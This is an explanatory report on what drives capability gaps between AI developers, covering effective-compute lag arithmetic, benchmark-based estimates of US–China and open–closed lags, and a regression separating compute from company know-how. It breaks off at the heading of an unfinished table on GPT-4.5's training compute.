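# What drives capability gaps between AI developers, and how policy changes them

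## What a capability gap is and what goes into a model

A capability gap is the difference between what two AI developers' best models can do on the same date. Analysts usually state it as a length of time. If one company has a model in January and a competitor first matches it in August, the competitor's lag is seven months. The developer that reaches a capability first is the leader, and the one that reaches it later is the follower. The most capable existing models at any date make up the frontier. Companies also run models in-house that outsiders cannot use, so the best released models are called the public frontier.

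A developer may lead because it has more chips, a better method, better data, or more experienced staff. The cause matters for policy. Export controls on chips do little about a lead that comes from know-how, and keeping methods secret has little effect when the leader's advantage is in chips. Telling these causes apart requires a rough idea of how developers build models.

### How developers make a large model

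A large language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets these strengths, which are called the model's weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. The three that matter most here are pretraining, post-training (especially its reinforcement learning) and serving.

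In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its methods in unusual detail. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts that run at about 10^25 operations. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

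Pretraining produces a base model that has learned a lot but is awkward to use. Developers then fine-tune it on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek did this separately for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields to produce a set of specialist models, then trained one model to imitate them all. Each agent task needs a problem, a software environment to act in and a way to check the result. Making good tasks used to take a lot of manual work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a follow-up from September, describes AI agents that build and check such tasks in bulk, with millions of isolated environments running at once.

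Serving means running the finished model for users. Every word of output takes computation, so models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need more. Serving also provides material for further training. At DeepSeek, for example, employees and outside partners volunteer records of their daily work with the latest model, and the company turns the failures into new training tasks.

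### The five inputs

Every stage of developing a model uses compute, which means computing work or the capacity to do it. Analysts count it in operations (FLOP) or in numbers of a standard chip. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development rather than final training runs. The compute used for research runs is called experiment compute. Compute is what economists call a rival good, because while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can. So far the top companies have increased their compute faster than the world's total stock of AI chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that stock. The research group Epoch AI expects that this may stop being possible within a few years, after which their growth would depend much more directly on how many chips the world makes.

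Algorithms are the methods used to build a model, including the design of the network, the procedure that updates the weights, and the recipe for reinforcement learning. Once somebody publishes a method, anyone can use it, and other developers do. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, and even that share is probably an overestimate, because developers like to cite their own work. Copying a method takes far less compute than the experiments needed to discover it.

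Data includes the pretraining text, the worked examples and the reinforcement learning tasks. A dataset is easy to copy, but its owner can keep it private. Nearly everyone can use the public web, but not another developer's user records or purpose-built training environments. This private data may now matter a great deal. DeepSeek writes that it used no new post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and that better data and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains". DeepSeek is judging its own work, though it had no obvious reason to understate the role of its algorithms. Private data can also leak through the product, because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of what the original developer paid for.

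Talent is the supply of skilled researchers and engineers. It is also rival, since a person normally works for one developer at a time. These people choose the data mix, design the experiments and decide when to abandon a run. Post-training is especially labour-intensive, although machine-generated data is reducing the amount of human work it requires.

Tacit know-how is practical skill that is hard to write down and passes mainly through working with those who have it. The V4 report describes how the model's error kept jumping upwards during training. Going back to an earlier saved state helped for a while, and then the jumps returned. The engineers traced them to extreme values in one part of the network and found two fixes by trial and error. One fix uses slightly out-of-date weights to decide which part of the network handles each token, and the other caps the extreme values. DeepSeek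 admits that it has no full theory of why either works. Now that the fixes are published, anybody can copy them, but readers are unlikely to learn from a written report how to judge which odd-looking curve is worth a week of investigation. Know-how is not strictly a rival good, because an engineer who teaches a colleague still has the skill, but it doesn't spread without the engineer. A developer that hires a brilliant graduate gains talent, and it gains know-how as well if the person it hires has already kept a trillion-parameter training run going through weeks of problems.

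### Three gaps

The closest race is among American companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also names xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American model makers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked above GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top of the index since February 2024.

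The gap that governments argue about is the one between the United States and China. China has no clear top three developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun and others also have their own model families. New developers keep appearing, such as the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Gul reports that Meituan trained the model without any Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company will ever overtake the Americans on every measure, and that different companies will pull ahead in different skills, as ByteDance has in video generation. If he is right, the size of the national gap depends on whether one compares the best all-round models or the best models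 for each skill.

The last gap is between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading American models are closed. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models). GLM-5.3 scores as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

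The national gap and the open–closed gap are different, though people often treat them as the same because the best open models are Chinese. They would no longer match if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released its best model's weights. The open–closed gap is also partly a matter of choice, since a leader could eliminate it at once by publishing its weights, which are the product of all five inputs. Others could then run the model and distil from it, but they would still lack most of what they need to build the next one.

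### From a ratio to a number of months

To compare developers that differ in both hardware and method, researchers multiply the two into a single quantity, effective compute:

**E = C × A**

C is the physical compute in the training run. A is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to some baseline, so a developer with A = 3 needs one operation where the baseline method needs three. Hardware goes into C, and A has to absorb the rest: algorithms, data, talent and know-how. Experiment compute works through A as well, because it is how developers find better methods. (The term has a second meaning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" for the research labour that a stock of chips can supply when it runs AI researchers, which is a different quantity.)

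If g is the yearly growth rate of ln E, the lag in years is

**lag = ln(E leader / E follower) / g**

Logarithms appear because effective compute grows by multiplication. Suppose, for illustration, that physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. Then E grows 13.5-fold a year, and g = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.60. If the leader has five times the follower's effective compute, the lag is ln 5 / 2.60 ≈ 1.61 / 2.60 ≈ 0.62 years, or about 7.4 months.

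Taking logarithms also splits the lag between its causes. If the fivefold gap comes from 2.5 times the chips and twice the efficiency, compute accounts for 4.2 of the 7.4 months and the factors in A account for the other 3.2.

The assumed growth rate for compute is slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. A longer Epoch AI series, which covers AI models of all kinds since 2010, gives 4.4-fold a year.

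Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The February 2026 forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 9-fold for the models with the best algorithms, with a range from 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but warns that his guess might change from day to day. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls, arguably the right measure for a developer trying to catch up.

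With compute growing 5-fold a year, the same fivefold gap converts into months as follows.

| Efficiency growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth of E per year | Lag for a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of the range in Bengio and colleagues | 10-fold | 8.4 months |
| 3-fold | the illustration above | 15-fold | 7.1 months |
| 6-fold | high end of the range in Bengio and colleagues | 30-fold | 5.7 months |
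| 10-fold | best guess from Epoch AI | 50-fold | 4.9 months |
| 60-fold | catch-up estimate from MIRI | 300-fold | 3.4 months |

So seven months is a reasonable illustration, though with faster efficiency growth the true figure for such a gap could be half that. The ratio between the leader's model and the follower's is five in every row of this table, and the lag is shorter in some rows only because faster progress covers the same distance in less time.

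The formula also rests on assumptions that real developers break. One is that leader and follower grow at the same rate. If a chip shortage held the growth of the follower's effective compute to 8-fold a year, the follower would need 9.3 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Another is that C and A are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments are tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold at the scale of frontier training. If it does, a follower with fewer chips gains less from the same published method, and part of the apparent gap in algorithms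 is a gap in compute.

The lag matters for safety because a dangerous capability seldom stays exclusive to the developer that reaches it first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that as methods improve, the developer with the largest compute budget reaches a given capability first. Further improvements then bring it within reach of smaller budgets, by which time the largest developer has moved on to something stronger. The leader can use the time before others catch up, called its lead time, to study the capability, build safeguards and warn those who will have to defend against it. If the lag is seven months, a model found in January to be good at breaking into computer networks will have an equal elsewhere by August, and nobody can recall that equal if it is an open-weight model.

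## How large the gaps are and how they are measured

In the summer of 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese model trailed the best American one ranged from a couple of weeks to eleven months. Most of them were about the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The analysts disagreed mainly because they used different tests and defined the gap differently.

### From test scores to months

To measure a lag in months, analysts first need to put all the models on one scale. The ECI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students and whole benchmarks are the questions. The predicted result of a model with capability C is

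**score = σ(s × (C − D))**

where D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability that earns 50%), s is how steeply scores rise around that point, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. A model therefore doesn't need to have taken every test, and the difficulty of each test counts. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the ECI to indexes with hand-picked weights for these reasons. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

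The next step is to list, by date, the main closed models that raised the record before Epoch AI made its May 2026 estimate.

| Release date | Closed model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 |
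| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 159.4 |

On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag on 20 April was about five months. The lag then grew by a day every day, and without a better open model it would have reached 6.3 months by 28 May. Epoch AI calculates this lag for every day in a period and averages the results.

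The scores are noisy, though. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which covers the scores of almost every model in the table. Epoch AI therefore randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. Under this lenient rule, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months, but it rises to six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

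A rough calculation favours the longer figure. The record rose by 5.9 points between 18 November and 23 April, or about 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points over the months covered by its lag estimate. At 14 points a year, the record takes about seven months to rise by 8 points.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure of four months is weak evidence that the gap grew, because it lies well inside that interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The gap also varied widely over the period. It closed completely for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and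 reopened that September when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, with the maximum dating from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average is twice the average lag for open-weight models, even though the best open models are now Chinese, probably in part because Meta's models counted as open but not as Chinese. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for ties here, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

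Governments have run their own tests. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also uses item response theory, but on individual tasks, and it gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a four-month lag on narrow cyber tasks, but a seven-month lag on long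 simulated attacks, where a model must chain many steps together. AISI's earlier internal tests had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each "era". OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1, an open model, matched it 8.5 months later. The agentic era began in late 2025, and open models matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. However, three eras are very few data points for a trend, and six months is about 70% of 8.5, not half. They also measure only the time taken to match the *first* model of an era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. By the time Kimi K2.6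 matched Opus 4.5, the ECI record had been broken several times.

The gaps reported in autumn are at the long end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, as well as the October cyber estimate of six to seven months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed's figure is a projection and the other two measure particular skills, so none of them shows that the overall gap has widened since the spring.

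### Public and private tests

Developers can study a public benchmark and train on similar tasks, which is much harder when the test's owner keeps the questions private. In a spring 2026 forum study of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The study used a simpler method than the ECI. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a score threshold to when an open model did, with thresholds usually set every 5%.

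The measured gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro also depended on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's benchmarks put it level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. In CAISI's test, V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public benchmarks, with 97% against 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. The gap was larger on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite software in another programming language, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

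As an American agency, CAISI may have an interest in finding a large American lead, but it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. This check matters because evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap. Private tests can also favour closed models because some closed developers have had access to questions or have seen them pass through their own services.

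Still, the private results are probably closer to what users experience. Developers tune for public tests because customers and journalists look at them, and ordinary work is more like an unseen task than a familiar one. The choice of tasks also affects the measured gap. In the forum study, DeepSeek's original R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. On the composite that Cloutier and colleagues used, DeepSeek matched the same model only with its updated R1, after 8.5 months.

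### Percentages, and looking back or ahead

Some of the smallest gaps reported in the press are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a shortfall of 6% for Chinese models in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the shortfall at around 3%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the tests were rising. The percentages also shrink on their own as tests become too easy, because no model can score above 100%. In the CAISI results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the shortfall in the same month is 3% on competition mathematics, 6% on graduate science and 44% on PortBench.

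Months have an ambiguity of their own. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is today. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach where the leader is today. Suppose the follower is d points behind, the leader gains a points a year and the follower gains b. Then

**backward lag = d / a  and  forward lag = d / b**

The backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. They are equal only if both developers improve at the same speed. If the gap is 8 points, and the leader gains 16 points a year and the follower 12, the backward lag is six months and the forward lag is eight. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward lag, because it requires only past data. The forward lag is the one that matters for lead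 time, and it has to be forecast.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, and many people took its scores as proof that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those three models had been out for seven weeks.

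Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work. None tested cybersecurity, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs itself. Scaling01 then calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and on the broader ECI. The nearest-model figures in the table come from the American models just above and just below Kimi K3, and the trend figures come from lines fitted through each country's best models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi made an overall judgement instead.

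| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| thezvi's judgement | at least 4, median guess 6 |
| ECI, from Mythos Preview's launch until the Chinese trend reaches its score | 11 |

The last row gives projected dates for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that only selected organisations could use. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. A Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027 if the trend for China as a whole continued. Moonshot would reach it in December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, if its steeper trend continued.

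Kimi K3's ECI of 155.5 was provisional, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that interval, Kimi K3 would have matched GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. So the ECI doesn't rule out a lag of less than three months, though it is much less consistent with a lag of only a few weeks.

The gap is clearer in the cyber results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models built exploits that let an attacker run any code for an average of 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but behind the leading American models at 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts,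 which four closed models had already managed.

Everyday use is also evidence of a gap. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built, yet they say SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this to both Anthropic's better product and the limits of benchmarks, so some of the preference doesn't reflect capability. The combined evidence suggests that Kimi K3 is about level with the frontier in some kinds of coding and roughly four to six months behind overall.

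### Gaps among the American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it scored 156.2 on the ECI, a level that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155.1 and was about two months behind the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led for two weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. These lags leave out Epoch AI's allowance for noise, and the confidence intervals of all these models overlap heavily, so their order matters less than how small the differences are.

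By September the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were two points apart. Scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains about 14 points a year and Anthropic about 18, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included. At those rates, a two-point gap equals four to seven weeks of progress. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so the next release can erase a lead of that size.

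Most estimates of the American lead measure the lead of whichever one or two American companies are in front at the time. Other American developers can be behind Chinese ones. Google, for example, had fallen behind the leading Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index by July, according to scaling01.

### Models that the leaders have not released

Nearly all these figures describe the public frontier, and the dates on which the leaders release their models are partly a business and safety decision. If both sides delay their releases, then

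**real lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay**

The leader's delay before releasing a model can be long. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, about three and a half months before the general public got a comparable model, Fable 5, in June. Followers' delays are harder to determine. Scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American developers might add a month to the real gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, so they cannot explain why catch-up times have fallen.

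Counting restricted models can change who is in the lead. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the public record with 159.4 points, but Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview would have taken the lead with an estimated 161. The gap between restricted and public models is larger for dangerous skills. CAISI tested four models on the same browser flaws it later used to test Kimi K3, and scored how far each got towards a working exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was 16 percentage points, almost as large as GPT-5.5's 20-point lead over GLM-5.2.

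More recent models may be further ahead. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). "Far more powerful" can't be converted into a lead in months. But if the leaders did stop releasing their best models, the gap between public models would close as followers caught up with the last released versions, while the gap between the developers' best models, including unreleased ones, could stay the same or grow.

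Something like this may have happened on a small scale with Kimi K3. In July it scored about five points below Fable 5, and many commentators said the race was even. Scaling01 argued at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably already finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back. By September both were on the index, and GPT-6 Astra was more than ten points above Kimi K3's July score. Other Chinese models had come out by then, so the gap between the US and China probably grew by less than that.

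## Separating compute from company know-how in the statistics

A lag in months doesn't explain why the follower is behind. Statistics can help, because hundreds of models now have both a public test score and a rough figure for training compute. If two companies train models with equal compute at about the same time and one company's models keep scoring higher, that company probably knows or has something the other doesn't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, though this figure doesn't describe the gap between rivals.

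### The regression

Mertens and colleagues collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with up to ten answers per question, and corrected it for lucky guesses. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. For training compute they used the rule of six operations per parameter per token. They then fitted this equation, in which y is the score as a fraction:

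**ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect**

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Log-odds are suitable because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

The period effect is the average advantage of later models over those released before October 2023, at equal compute. The company effect is the average advantage of one developer's models over those of small developers, at equal compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate the company effect separately for ten major developers. The model effect is whatever remains. These three effects together make up A in the equation E = C × A.

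An effect in log-odds means little by itself, so it helps to ask how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount. If an effect of size v is worth as much as multiplying compute by M, then 0.789 × log₁₀(M) = v, and therefore

**M = 10^(v / 0.789)**

For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, the period effect is 0.692. Dividing it by the compute coefficient, 0.789, gives 0.877, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times (10^0.877) as much compute to reach the same score. The effect was already 0.702 for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, so on this test the field's shared methods improved a lot between the first and middle periods and then stopped improving.

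The same formula converts the company effects.

| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3× |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5× |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23× |
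| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60× |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 61× |

Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, although neither had the most capable model. Their strength was getting high scores from small models.

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A 95% interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to about 550 times the efficiency of a small developer. Even the small standard errors are probably underestimates, because Mertens and colleagues cluster their errors by developer. For a company with its own effect in the equation, this method leaves out the scatter among the company's own models.

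Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of that scatter got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for who built each model and when. Some of this difference must reflect choices such as tuning a model for one kind of task, and some is probably error in the compute figures.

The comparison group also includes many developers that fine-tune somebody else's model, so its 770 leaderboard models come from only 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tunes one of Meta's models benefits from Meta's pretraining know-how but still counts as a small developer. The company effects therefore probably understate how far ahead a major developer is of a newcomer starting from nothing.

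### Dividing up the variation

It is hard to measure how much each factor matters across the whole sample because the factors overlap. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical study of what benchmarks measure, found that later models are also larger. A regression can therefore attribute the same improvement to either date or compute. Mertens and colleagues handle this with a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

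Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, company alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 50%. If compute goes into the regression first, it gets 40 points and company adds 10. If company goes first, it gets 20 and compute adds 30. The Shapley method averages over both orders, which gives compute 35 points and company 15. With three factors (compute, period and company), there are six orders to average over.

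In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, company 14% and period about 7%. The other 47% is variation between individual models that none of the three explains. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. They also analyze the larger and smaller halves of those 122 models separately. Across the full sample, the 122 models and the two halves, the company share ranges from 14% to 34%.

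These shares depend on how widely each factor varies in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th percentile, so compute is bound to explain a lot. Rivals at the frontier differ much less in compute. Having twice a rival's compute adds 0.789 × 0.301 ≈ 0.24 in log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 56%. The 41-fold spread between models corresponds to 1.27, the difference between 35% and 65%. So when two companies have similar compute budgets, how well a particular model turned out can easily matter more than which one had more compute.

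### Where the 80–90% comes from

The headline number comes from a different calculation, in which Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to "scale alone".

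Both percentages depend partly on the amount of compute used as the zero point for the total. That amount can't be zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Both percentages are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 operations. With a starting point of 10^21, they would be 62% and 84%.

The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. The table below gives this change in log-odds. It also includes a second comparison, between the first model in the data to reach a modest score of 15% and the smallest model from a major developer that later reached the same score.

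| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the top, compute accounts for more than the entire gain. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, or 3.7 powers of ten, and at 0.789 per power of ten that predicts a gain of 2.9. At the modest score, by contrast, Minitron 4B matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared methods and company know-how contributed about equally to the saving. Including small developers raises the saving to about 8,000-fold. A follower can therefore reach an old capability level with far fewer chips.

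Both columns compare models from different years. The first shows how the best score rose over time, and a factor can account for most of that rise without explaining why one company is ahead of another today. If all developers had increased their compute 5,000-fold together, compute would explain nearly all the progress but none of the gap between them.

The starting point also exaggerates the growth in compute. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in this dataset, but GPT-4 had come out months earlier, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about 25 times as many as Llama 2 70B. The frontier's compute grew by far less than 5,000-fold when measured from GPT-4.

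### Guesses about compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the size of their models. For 16 models, the study relies on estimates from LifeArchitect, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. He based his estimate for xAI's Grok-3 partly on its benchmark performance, which makes it somewhat circular to use such estimates to explain benchmark performance. However, xAI's chief executive later gave the same number as Thompson, 3 trillion parameters.

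The study lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27, operations, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. As part of its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35–40% of the chips' top speed, that comes to between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how these figures change compute's contribution if the slope stays at 0.789.

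| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | Operations | Compute's part of the +2.5 gain |
|---|---|---|
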